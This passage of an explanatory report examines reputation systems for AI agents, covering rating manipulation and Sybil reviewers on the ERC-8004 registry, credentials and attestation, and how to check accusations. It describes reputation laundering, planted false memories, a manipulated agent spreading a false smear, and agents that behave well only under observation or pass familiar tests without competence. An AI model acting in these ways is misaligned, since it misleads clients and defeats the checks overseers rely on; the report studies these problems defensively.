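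Mass registration can have innocent causes. An account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so it was handing out identities to others. The registries have also grown since May. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

### Ratings on different scales

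The standard deliberately lets developers record whatever they find useful, including star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 732 records tagged "revenues" average about 1,640, while all 2,946 records tagged "trade" have a value of 0. Averaging different kinds of records produces a meaningless score. For example, if one client gives an agent 95 for quality and another records revenue of 1,640, the mean is 867.5.

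Choosing a single tag helps only if everyone using it rates on the same scale. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher. Some clients were evidently rating out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could mean very good or very bad.

Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets were uncorrelated. The two sets could both be accurate, because reviewers on BSC often rated qualities such as personality and knowledge, while many on Base assessed financial risk. Still, a purchasing agent can't assume that a good score on one chain predicts a good score on another.

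### What it costs to move a mean

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*. A single new rating changes the mean to any target *τ* if its value is

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The registry accepts values as large as ±10³⁸, so a single rating can outweigh any number of honest ones. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to 0.

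Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an agent with few ratings would still be easy to promote. To lift a mean from *m* to *τ* using only perfect ratings, an attacker needs

*n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

of them. If a buyer requires a score of 90, an agent with one rating of 80 needs one more rating, of 100, while an agent with 100 ratings averaging 80 needs 100 more. Most agents are closer to the first case, since rated agents had an average of 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect rating was enough to take the median agent past 90.

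The median fee for submitting one record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, 100 false ratings would cost 27 cents, plus the cost of setting up wallets if the attacker wants the ratings to appear to come from different clients.

Xiong and colleagues compare this fee with the money that agents on Base received through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. Agents with at least one traceable payment had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the fee, and a mean of $16.74. The comparison is rough, because an agent's past income isn't the amount that an attacker could steal, but it shows that a typical agent had little at stake. The researchers didn't investigate whether buyers relied on the scores or lost money because of them, so their results show that manipulation was cheap but not that it was profitable.

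### Medians and caps

A more robust average would block some of these attacks. Suppose nine honest clients have rated the invoicing agent 90, 92, 94, 95, 95, 96, 96, 97 and 100. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 95. The table shows the effect of adding false ratings. In the last column, each wallet can contribute only one rating.

| False ratings added | Mean | Median | Median, one rating per wallet |
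|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| One of −855 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| One of 0 | 85.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Twenty of 0, all from one wallet | 29.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Eight of 0, from eight wallets | 50.3 | 90 | 90 |
| Ten of 0, from ten wallets | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The median ignores how extreme a false rating is, so a single one does no harm here. But it fails completely once false ratings outnumber honest ones, and one wallet can supply them all if nothing limits its contribution. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base that had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Capping each reviewer's contribution solves this problem for both the median and the mean. With the cap, the twenty zeros from one wallet would lower the mean to 85.5 instead of 29.5.

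A cap per wallet does nothing against an attacker with ten wallets, who would pay less than three cents in fees on Base for ten ratings. It also does little about a reviewer that rates many agents once each. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents. One address had submitted 645 of the 980 records, covering 576 agents, so most of these agents had received only one record from it. Almost all of its records had tags concerning trust or liveness (whether the agent responds at all), and Liu attributes them to automated monitoring. Such monitoring may be useful, but a reader could mistake its results for the opinions of many satisfied clients.

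The trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of ratings from both the top and the bottom, then averages the rest. With the nine honest clients' ratings and one false rating of 0, dropping two from each end leaves a mean of 94.7. The method resists attack only while false ratings make up a smaller share than the one dropped from each end.

All these methods need more ratings than most agents have. With two ratings, the median equals the mean, and trimming the highest and lowest removes both.

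Robust averages can also hide real misconduct against a minority of clients. If the invoicing agent steals from four of its ten clients, and those four rate it 0 while the other six rate it 95, the mean falls to 57 but the median stays at 95. A buyer worried about rare but serious harm would do better to investigate the lowest ratings separately.

### Ratings without evidence of a dealing

Few ratings came with any evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues searched the files linked to feedback for a proof of payment or a reference to a specific task. They found neither for 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC.

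A client could have paid for a service without mentioning it, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they had written 5.1% of the feedback. The test is lenient, because a reviewer that paid one agent and rated another would pass. But a reviewer that used a free service or paid by some other method would fail, even if its opinion was genuine. The result rules out x402 payments behind about 95% of the feedback on Base, but it doesn't rule out other dealings.

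### How many reviewers may be Sybils

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers under common control by identifying the address that first sent each reviewer the blockchain's own currency. A new wallet usually needs this currency to pay fees. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they placed B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They did not count smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, as funders. The next table shows how much feedback came from reviewers that shared a funder with others, and what happened when the researchers removed that feedback.

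| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The three rows are shares of different totals. On BSC, 59.2% of reviewers is only 45 wallets, but they wrote nearly all the feedback. The last row leaves out agents that were never rated, which were the large majority on Ethereum and BSC.

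A shared funder is evidence of common control, but strangers can share one too. Two people who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets may both receive it from the exchange's address. Excluding smart contracts wouldn't solve this, because exchanges often pay out from ordinary wallets. If a company gives its customers a little currency to get started, their wallets would also appear to belong to one person. Tracing funding through several steps makes these errors larger, since one exchange could link its customers to everyone they later funded. Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchange addresses and give no false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call the flagged reviewers participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

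The records with proof of payment give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 records cited a payment, and the test flagged the reviewers behind 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues argue that this high rate shows that such proofs are worth little, because reviewers can enter anything. But they also report that 669 of the records cite the number of an actual transfer, and that all but one of these transfers went to the same escrow service, which holds a client's money until the job is done. At least 612 of the 669 records must have come from flagged reviewers. Attackers may have hired their own agents or copied the numbers of other people's payments, but the test may also have flagged real customers whose wallets had a common funder.

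The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of those records and submitted 6,295 of them in their busiest 24 hours. Unrelated reviewers who only used the same exchange would be unlikely to behave this way.

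Xiong and colleagues traced 80 wallets on Base to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The wallets received their first currency through a smart contract. The funding test excludes this kind of funding, so it can also miss Sybils.

Among agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9.1 points on BSC and barely changed it on Base. The drop on Ethereum is what one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. The operators on BSC and Base may instead have been attacking competitors, running automated tests or filling a new registry to make it look busy, so automation alone doesn't show that an operator wanted to inflate scores. Whatever the operators' motives, their ratings don't represent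 independent clients and would mislead a buyer who assumed they did.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard, but they didn't build or test them. Some would be fairly simple. The registry could define a common test for whether an agent is live, and directories could hide agents that fail it. Each tag could have a fixed unit and range, with one tag reserved for an overall rating. The summary could use a median or trimmed mean, limit how much each reviewer contributes, and give more weight to scores backed by several reviewers with evidence. Some developers already do part of this. Helixa, a service for agents on Base, calculates its own score instead of using the registry's mean, but only buyers who use Helixa benefit.

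The researchers also want every rating to refer to a dealing that the registry can verify, such as a completed payment. This would stop the scheduling agent from rating the invoicing agent without having hired it. The requirement would be less effective against false praise, because an attacker can hire its own agent, pay it $10, leave a rating and keep the $10 minus fees. It would also prevent clients of free services from leaving ratings. Xiong and colleagues suggest that if compulsory evidence proves impractical, the summary should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.

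A reputation system could make larger attacks cost more by requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, or by weighting ratings by the amount paid. A stake would still need a fair judge of disputes. Weighting by payment would let large clients outvote small ones, and an attacker could still recover money it paid to itself.

The most ambitious proposal is to limit influence by principal instead of by wallet. The registry would group wallets by shared funding or verified identity, block each group from rating its owner's agent, and cap each group's contribution. In the example with ten false wallets, this would restore the median to 95 if all ten had the same funder. But if the nine honest clients had all bought their currency on one exchange, the registry would count them as one reviewer. Two false wallets with separate funders could then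 outvote them and bring the median down to 0. Grouping by funding would therefore need a reliable list of exchanges, and attackers could still try to get each wallet's first currency from a different source.

### Activity that the blockchain doesn't record

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David reported that about 95% of agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026 were inactive. Registered agents rarely rated one another, and most ratings came from ordinary wallets. OB-David took this as a sign that the registry had not yet become a trust network among agents. An ordinary wallet can belong to a person or a program, so the ratings don't show how many raters were human.

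One reply on the forum pointed out that agents might be working together and evaluating each other elsewhere, and recording only some of this activity on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording small dealings. An agent with no ratings could therefore be busy and well regarded by clients who never use the registry.

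This is a good reply to the claim that the agents are idle, but a weaker defence of the registry as a source of reputation, because a purchasing agent can use only what the registry contains. If Sybils publish their experiences and honest clients don't, the scores become less representative. Another participant suggested that agents could prove the integrity of their dealings without making them public, and that small groups with a verifiable process might be a better start than a registry for everyone.

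### Votes and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook uses votes instead of ratings, but they raise the same questions about who is behind them. As on Microsoft's forum, a vote records approval rather than reliability, and an owner with many accounts can cast many votes.

One extreme value may distort the average of 88 accounts per person. Gal Nagli, who works for the security firm Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts. If the average includes those, everyone else averaged about 59. A limit of one vote per account would still let someone with 59 accounts outvote dozens of people who each had one agent. A limit per owner would be fairer if the forum could tell when several owner profiles belonged to the same person.

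Humans reportedly directed much of Moltbook's activity, but the exact share is uncertain and can't be calculated from account totals. An agent's karma may reflect what its owner wrote, or what an intruder wrote while the database was exposed, so karma is a poor guide to what the agent will do on its own.

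## Attestation and the question of what a reputation attaches to

ERC-8004 attaches ratings to a wallet, and Moltbook attaches karma to an account. On both, a reader often can't tell who or what is behind the name. Signed statements could fill some of this gap. Before handing over a year of supplier records, the purchasing agent might want four of them about the invoicing agent:

- who is responsible for it
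- which model, instructions and tools it is running
- what it did on earlier jobs
- who vouches for the quality of that work

Each needs a different signer and method, and one doesn't substitute for another. For example, a company can truthfully accept responsibility for an agent whose software it has never examined.

### Issuing, presenting, checking and revoking a credential

Suppose a trade association issues credentials to agents, and the invoicing agent's principal is an accounting firm. The firm first generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. The association looks the firm up in the company register and confirms that the agent holds the private key by having it sign a random number. The association then writes a statement that the agent with this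 public key belongs to this firm, adds an expiry date, and signs the statement with its own private key.

When the purchasing agent later asks for identification, it sends a new random number. The invoicing agent returns the credential together with its signature on that number. Without this second signature, anyone who had copied the credential could present it as their own. Many agents carry credentials with this weakness. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that bearer tokens and static API keys (strings that give a program access to an online service) don't prove identity, because whoever obtains one can use it. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

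The purchasing agent then checks that the association's signature matches the association's public key, that the signature on the random number matches the key in the credential, that the credential has not expired, and that the association has not revoked it. The agent also needs a reason to trust this association on this subject, which no calculation can supply.

If a thief copies the private key, the firm can ask the association to add the credential to a public list of revoked ones. This protects only those who check the list, and a purchasing agent that downloads it once a day might accept the stolen credential for almost a day. Credentials that expire after ten minutes would limit the damage without a list, but the association would have to issue 144 a day for every agent, and if its server failed, agents would be unable to identify themselves after at most ten minutes. Neither method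 recovers records that the thief has already received.

A valid signature also doesn't make a statement true. The association may have relied on forged papers, or someone may have stolen its key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key, got into government email accounts, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Checking the signatures alone could not have exposed the forgeries, because the key was genuine.

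### Who is responsible for an agent

The World Wide Web Consortium, which standardises web technology, has published formats for both the name and the statement. A decentralised identifier is a string that leads to a document listing its holder's public keys. The document may be on a website or a blockchain, and the holder can usually replace a stolen key without changing the identifier. A verifiable credential is a statement, like the association's, that an issuer signs about the holder of an identifier.

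Anyone can create a thousand decentralised identifiers, so an identifier on its own shows only that the same key holder has returned. The credential links it to a responsible party, and that link is as reliable as the issuer's checks. Credentials naming one firm would show the purchasing agent that fifty accusers had a common principal, but credentials naming fifty shell companies set up by that firm would not.

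A credential that names the firm still doesn't show that the firm allowed a particular action. South and collaborators, in a Stanford project with Consumer Reports, propose a framework for delegating authority to agents so that others can authenticate and audit the delegation. Typically, the principal signs in to a server and approves a limited set of powers. The server then issues a signed token that lists the principal, the agent, the powers and an expiry date. The purchasing agent's token might let it send supplier names but not bank details, and the service holding the records would refuse any request outside those limits. If the agent hires another agent, it should pass on only the powers the task needs.

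People commonly give an agent their own passwords instead. The service then can't tell the agent from the person, and nobody can establish afterwards which of them acted. NIST considers existing standards a good starting point for companies that run their own agents. Consumer agents are harder to handle because the shop or bank they deal with has little control over how the agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user.

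Delegation proves that an agent had permission to act, but not that its principal intended what it did. The manipulated agent that started the smear on Microsoft's forum was free to post there, so a token authorising its posts would have been valid even though the accusation was false. Requiring the principal to approve every post might have caught it, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

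### What signing an Agent Card proves

An A2A Agent Card is a file that an operator publishes so that other agents can find and use its agent. It lists the agent's name, provider, web address, skills and login method. The operator can sign the card. If the signing key demonstrably belongs to the provider, the signature shows that the provider issued this text and that nobody has altered it since.

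This prevents an impostor from copying the invoicing agent's card, changing the address to its own server, and collecting the clients' records. But the card is still the provider's own description of its agent, and it stays valid if the operator replaces the model behind the address, as long as its text still applies.

### What configuration is running

Remote attestation can provide evidence about the software itself. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The purchasing agent sends a random number so nobody can replay an old answer. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer has certified. The purchasing agent then compares the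 fingerprint with that of a version that, say, a security firm has examined.

A match shows which program started, provided that the processor's isolation holds. It doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, since software written to steal data has a fingerprint too. For a match to be evidence of trustworthiness, someone must have inspected the code and published that version's fingerprint.

The fingerprint also covers only what the processor measured. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions and add notes to its memory, so a measurement taken at the start may soon be out of date. If the agent sends its text to a language model on a provider's servers, the measurement covers only the program that sends the text, and the provider would have to attest to the model separately. Operators may also be unwilling to reveal their instructions to an inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs would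 let an operator prove mathematically that a configuration is intact without disclosing it, and Hu and colleagues consider them the most serious current attempt to deal with this problem.

### What the agent did and who vouches for it

The client and the agent can both sign a receipt for a completed job. The receipt might contain the time, the price, and hashes of the request and the result. If the invoicing agent later denies having received a supplier file, the client can produce the file and show that it matches the hash in the receipt.

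A receipt signed only by the agent proves little, because an agent can sign receipts for jobs that never took place. Adding the client's signature makes the receipt better evidence, but one party may control both accounts. The receipt also covers only what the parties entered, so it might not show, for example, that the agent secretly copied the client's records.

An operator can also withhold the receipts of jobs that went badly. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *AgentReputation* that signatures authenticate the entries in a log but don't stop whoever runs the log from deleting some of them. They suggest storing hashes of the evidence on a blockchain, where no single participant can remove them. This would show that evidence was missing, but it wouldn't restore a deleted file or help with a job that nobody recorded.

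Vouching for the work requires a judgement as well as the record. An auditor might sign a statement that it recalculated all of the invoicing agent's March invoices and found no errors. A reader would know whose opinion this was and how the auditor reached it, but would still need to consider whether the auditor was competent, who paid for the audit, and whether the agent had withheld less favourable audits.

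### NIST's work on agent identity

An agent can check a stranger's credentials only if both sides use compatible formats. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026), nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative to encourage such standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent authentication and identity.

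The initiative's page invited comments on NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks what metadata an agent's identity needs. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the paper also asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an identity should persist or last for only one task. The last choice affects reputation. A stolen key does less harm if the identity lasts for only one task, but such an identity can't accumulate a record unless it is tied to something more permanent, such as the principal.

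More than 600 responses arrived. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved when the stakes rise. A record that the agent can't alter should show what it did. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and the project doesn't yet offer a tested design. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide.

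The project's latest documents refer to "SI agents" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For the same reason, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* refers to the NIST centre for this field as CAISSI, while the initiative's page uses CAISI.

These principles mainly cover who may access what, and who is accountable for it. A forum that followed all of them could trace the scheduling agent's accusation to a principal, but its members would still have to decide whether to believe it.

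### The case against reputation for agents

Hu and colleagues argue that better credentials won't make reputation work for language-model agents, because reputation presupposes a kind of party that these agents are not. Drawing on biology, game theory and economics, they list eight preconditions for reputation and argue that agents undermine all of them.

| Precondition | What it requires | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
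|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still there later | An operator can replace every part behind the name |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Updates, new instructions and drift change behaviour |
| Iteration | The same parties meet again | The next meeting may be with a different configuration |
| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Operators can wipe an agent's memory, and attackers can plant false memories |
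| Observability | Others see the conduct or hear of it reliably | An agent may behave well only under observation |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Punishment leaves the model's parameters unchanged |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing a cheat punished | Each agent works within its own context |

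Hu and colleagues trace all eight to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied. Their title compares agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose personality states may not share memories. Courts have considered holding each state responsible for its own acts, treating the states as symptoms, or holding the body responsible, but have never settled on one answer. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because agents don't have even a shared body.

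The most practical part of their argument is that ratings accumulate on a named account, while the account's configuration determines its behaviour. They cite an experiment in which giving a model a different persona increased toxic output up to sixfold, and an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries with 98.2% success. The account's name would not have changed in either case. They argue that decentralised identifiers, verifiable credentials and delegation tokens don't solve this problem, because all of them attach trust to a name or an address.

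They describe three ways to launder a record:

- **Config-swap laundering:** the operator changes the model, instructions or tools and keeps the account's good record. Providers can cause the same mismatch innocently by updating a model without notice.
- **Clean-slate laundering:** the operator whitewashes a bad record by starting again under a new account.
- **Fork laundering:** someone copies a trusted agent by studying its outputs, modifies the copy, and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

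Fork laundering is a weaker attack on trust scores than the other two. A copy under a new name starts with no ratings, so it gains only from clients who recognise the original's manner and assume the copy is equally reliable. Config-swap laundering is more dangerous because the agent keeps its high score even though the ratings behind it were earned under the old configuration.

The conclusion that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents goes further than these points support. A buyer who only wants to predict how an agent will do its next job needs the agent's behaviour to stay fairly stable and other people to report on it honestly, but doesn't need the agent to suffer. Hu and colleagues describe this predictive kind of reputation as "degraded" by changing behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't exist.

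Their argument is also theoretical. They cite an evaluation in which agents scored 0.0 for identifiability, but they didn't measure how quickly ratings stop predicting an agent's behaviour after its configuration changes. Old ratings would still be useful if a typical model update raised the error rate of invoices from 2% to 3%, but dangerous if it raised the rate to 40%.

### Constraints set in advance

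Hu and colleagues would prefer rules that restrict agents before they act. First, a cryptographic link would bind each agent's identity to its configuration, and any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Second, monitoring software would compare the agent's actions, as they happened, with a declared specification and look for sudden changes in behaviour. Third, the platform would automatically restrict, quarantine or shut down an agent that departed from its specification.

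This could be much better for the purchasing agent than a score. If the platform blocked all of the invoicing agent's connections except those for sending data to two approved servers, the purchasing agent would have less need to know whether the invoicing agent was honest. The guarantee would also still hold if the invoicing agent's model changed, as long as the new model ran behind the same block.

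The approach works best when someone can describe the forbidden act precisely. Software can block a connection to an unapproved server, but it has no comparable rule for blocking a careless security audit or a false accusation. Permitted actions can also do harm, for example if an approved server belongs to a thief. Communities would still need some way to judge the work and statements that the rules allow.

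Hu and colleagues acknowledge other unsolved problems. Nobody has settled how small a change should count as a new configuration, attackers may learn to imitate an agent's normal behaviour, and no one has studied how the three mechanisms would work together. Because their design resets reputations, it seems to leave scores in use between configuration changes.

### Rating the principal instead

One solution is to attach the reputation to the principal, who persists, remembers and loses money when clients leave. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, since a human at the end of a long chain may take the blame for events they neither understood nor controlled. It would fail completely for agents without a principal, such as those that have been abandoned but are still running, or that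 pay for their own computing. Hu and colleagues believe the web is moving in this direction.

This forecast is about open systems, and a community can choose to be closed. It could admit only agents with a credential naming a principal who accepts responsibility. The objection about long chains is more serious as a matter of fairness, but even a principal who can't predict an agent's actions can usually stop running it. Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", companies owned by humans and run by AI systems, which could hold property and be sued. They regard it as a useful complement, although it would make the company accountable rather than the agent.

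Hu and colleagues also answer a related objection, that corporations have reputations but no bodies. They reply that a corporation's reputation rests on the shareholders, executives and employees who suffer when it falls. This reply supports the opposing view, because an agent's reputation could rest on its principal in the same way.

A principal's score can hide a bad agent. Suppose a firm runs 50 agents that have each done 100 jobs, and one of them has stolen data on every job. The firm has 4,900 good outcomes and 100 bad ones, so its beta score would be 0.98 even if clients had detected every theft. Clients would need the agent's own record too, and that record is useful only if the agent hasn't changed.

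### Discounting a record when the configuration changes

Another reply is to keep scores but lower them when attestation reveals a change. Hu and colleagues already propose resetting scores, but they object that a complete identity would have to reflect every change in real time, including changes to the text in the model's input. They consider this unrealistic.

An agent's memory may change at every turn, so a platform that ties reputation to an attested configuration would have to choose which changes reset the score. If every new note did, no agent could build a record. If only changes to the model, instructions and tools did, an attacker could plant a false memory without affecting the score. Attestation alone can't determine which changes matter. It also can't expose an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the agent's configuration stays the same.

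The beta formula shows another flaw in a reset. The table lists two agents' scores after a configuration change under three possible rules.

| Record before the change | Score before | Erase everything | Keep a tenth of all outcomes | Keep a tenth of good outcomes and all bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 good, 0 bad | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 good, 18 bad | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

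Under a full reset, the bad agent's operator could raise its score from 0.14 to 0.50 by changing one word of its instructions. This would be clean-slate laundering without a new account. Keeping all the bad outcomes prevents this, but it would lower the agent's score from 0.14 to 0.06 even if the operator had honestly repaired the fault. A platform could offer such an operator a new evaluation, as Hu and colleagues suggest. This would be more informative than any fixed discount but would cost more.

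### Requiring a stake

A stake avoids some of these difficulties because the principal can lose it whichever model the agent was running. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make it unprofitable to create many false identities. But they argue that deposits shift the burden from reputation to economic regulation and don't solve the problems of the changeable configuration, the unstable persona and the detachable memory.

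The answer is correct but matters little to a client who mainly wants to avoid losses, because a large enough deposit can deter theft even though the agent feels nothing. But if the theft is of copied data, proof could take months to emerge, and the principal may have withdrawn the deposit by then. A deposit also doesn't show how competent an agent is, so a client choosing between two honest agents would still want to see their records.

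### Grading the record by its evidence

Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a design that makes records more informative. Each time somebody checks an agent's work, it stores the agent, the task, the method of checking and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The strength rating ranks methods by how informative they are and how well they resist manipulation. In their example, automated analysis of the code ranks lowest, running tests ranks higher, and review by an expert who is trying to find faults ranks highest.

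The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Within a card, recent outcomes and strong checks count for more. A program called the policy engine uses the cards to assign tasks, limit access to data, set the collateral an agent must put up, and decide how thoroughly to check the next job. So an agent with a limited record can get work by accepting closer checks or putting up more collateral.

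Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents competing to audit a program that handles $10 million. Alpha has done 500 debugging tasks, with 92% success in automated tests. Beta has done 50, with 88% success, but it has also completed 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful. A single score would favour Alpha. AgentReputation ranks Beta higher because it uses only the security cards, where Alpha has at most ten tasks that automated scanners checked.

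The result depends on how much less a scan counts than an expert review, which a ranking doesn't specify. Suppose Alpha passed all ten scans and the system used the beta formula. Beta would score 0.83. Alpha would score 0.92 if a scan counted as much as a review, and 0.67 if it counted a tenth as much. Alpha would outscore Beta whenever a scan counted for more than about 38% of a review. The policy engine could still reject Alpha by requiring expert-reviewed work, as it does in the example, but newcomers would then need some other way to get their first review.

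Chishti and colleagues list several open problems, including how to measure strength. Agents may learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, so the tests have to keep changing. Agents and their reviewers may collude, which the designers would counter by assigning reviewers at random and having others check the same work. Even honest experts disagree, so the reviewers need track records of their own. Outside reviewers may be unable to see a company's private code. The design is a concept, and Chishti and colleagues report no test of it.

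The same structure could help with accusations. Besides scoring the scheduling agent's accusations separately from its meetings, a forum could rank the ways of checking an accusation by how strong their evidence is. A comparison with network logs would count as strong evidence, and agreement from other agents would count as very weak evidence. In the smear on Microsoft's forum, dozens of supportive comments would then have added almost nothing to the accuser's record.

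AgentReputation doesn't prevent config-swap laundering, because its records identify the agent and the task but not the configuration that did the work. Beta could switch to a cheaper model after its thirtieth audit and keep its security card. Adding an attested fingerprint of the configuration to each entry would let the policy engine discount audits by an earlier configuration or require a new review. That would work only for agents whose operators can attest to the whole configuration, including a language model that may run on another company's servers.

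## Methods for checking a claim and correcting it

Even with an accurate record for every agent, a platform would still have to examine the accusation itself, whoever made it, to find out whether the invoicing agent took its clients' data. A full procedure would start with the first post and end with a correction sent to everyone who received the claim. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on people, but no one appears to have tested all of it on a community of agents.

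### Attaching evidence and counting sources

When a scheduling agent accuses an invoicing agent of misconduct, the forum should first ask the accuser for a claim that evidence could settle, such as "On 3 March the invoicing agent sent a client's supplier list to an outside server", and ask how it knows. The accuser can attach a log entry if it saw the transfer, or name the post where it read about it. If it can do neither, the forum can label the accusation unsupported before anyone votes on it.

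Software can easily check some of this. On the social network X, users write short notes through Community Notes to correct misleading posts. X also lets outside developers' AI programs propose notes, but tests the programs first. At least 95% of the links in a program's latest 50 notes must open, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. This test catches invented web addresses, but a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

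The forum then has to count sources instead of posts. Suppose 5% of theft accusations are true, and an agent is four times as likely to report a theft when the accused is guilty as when it is innocent. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies them by four.

| Reports | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 4 to 19 | 17% |
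| Two independent | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Three independent | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| Three copies of one | 4 to 19 | 17% |

A purchasing agent that doesn't know whether three matching reports are copies should put the probability of guilt far below 47%, the midpoint between the figures for copied and independent reports, because three reports are much more likely to match when agents copy each other. Suppose an agent reports a theft 40% of the time if the accused is guilty and 10% of the time if it is innocent, while a copier always repeats what it reads. If copying and independence seemed equally likely beforehand, the three reports should raise the probability of guilt only to about 20%. Even if independence had seemed 90% likely, the figure would be only 32%. To get close to 77%, the purchasing agent needs good evidence of where each report came from.

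### Provenance when agents paraphrase

A provenance record can supply that evidence. For each message, the platform stores the author, the time and the earlier messages it drew on. A checker can follow these links back to the original reports and count all posts based on the same report as one source.

In the second round of discussion of the turnip stories, Yan and colleagues told agents to check whether their sources were independent, but this didn't fix the problem in groups with a liar. Tracing claims to their sources can show which ones are copies, but not which of two original witnesses is lying.

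Paraphrasing makes copies harder to find. One agent may write that the invoicing agent "may have contacted an unknown server", a second that it "sent data to an unknown server", and a third that it "leaks client data". Each version sounds more certain than the last, and comparing the texts might not reveal that the second and third came from the first. In the privacy test on Microsoft's platform, the messages no longer identified the attacker after being rewritten once.

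The platform could record which messages were in an agent's input when it wrote a post, instead of relying on the agent to cite its sources honestly. But some independent reports would then look like copies. For example, a client's agent might read an accusation of theft, search its own logs and find a second theft. The platform should count the agent's report of the second theft separately because it includes evidence that the first report lacked.

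Such records would still have gaps. Signatures can prove who sent each message, but not where the sender got the accusation. An agent may have read it on another platform, or read it weeks ago and saved a note without its source.

### Hearing the accused

The checker should secure the relevant logs before notifying the accused agent, because a guilty agent could delete them. The checker should then send the exact claim and the evidence to both the agent and its principal, with a deadline for replying. The principal should receive them too because agents sometimes report things that their own logs contradict.

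A denial is weak evidence, since innocent and guilty parties both tend to deny accusations. A reply is more useful if an innocent party could produce it more easily than a thief could. Suppose the invoicing agent supplies complete network logs showing no transfer, and an innocent agent is ten times as likely as a thief to be able to do this. If three independent accusations had raised the probability of guilt to 77%, the logs would lower it to 25%.

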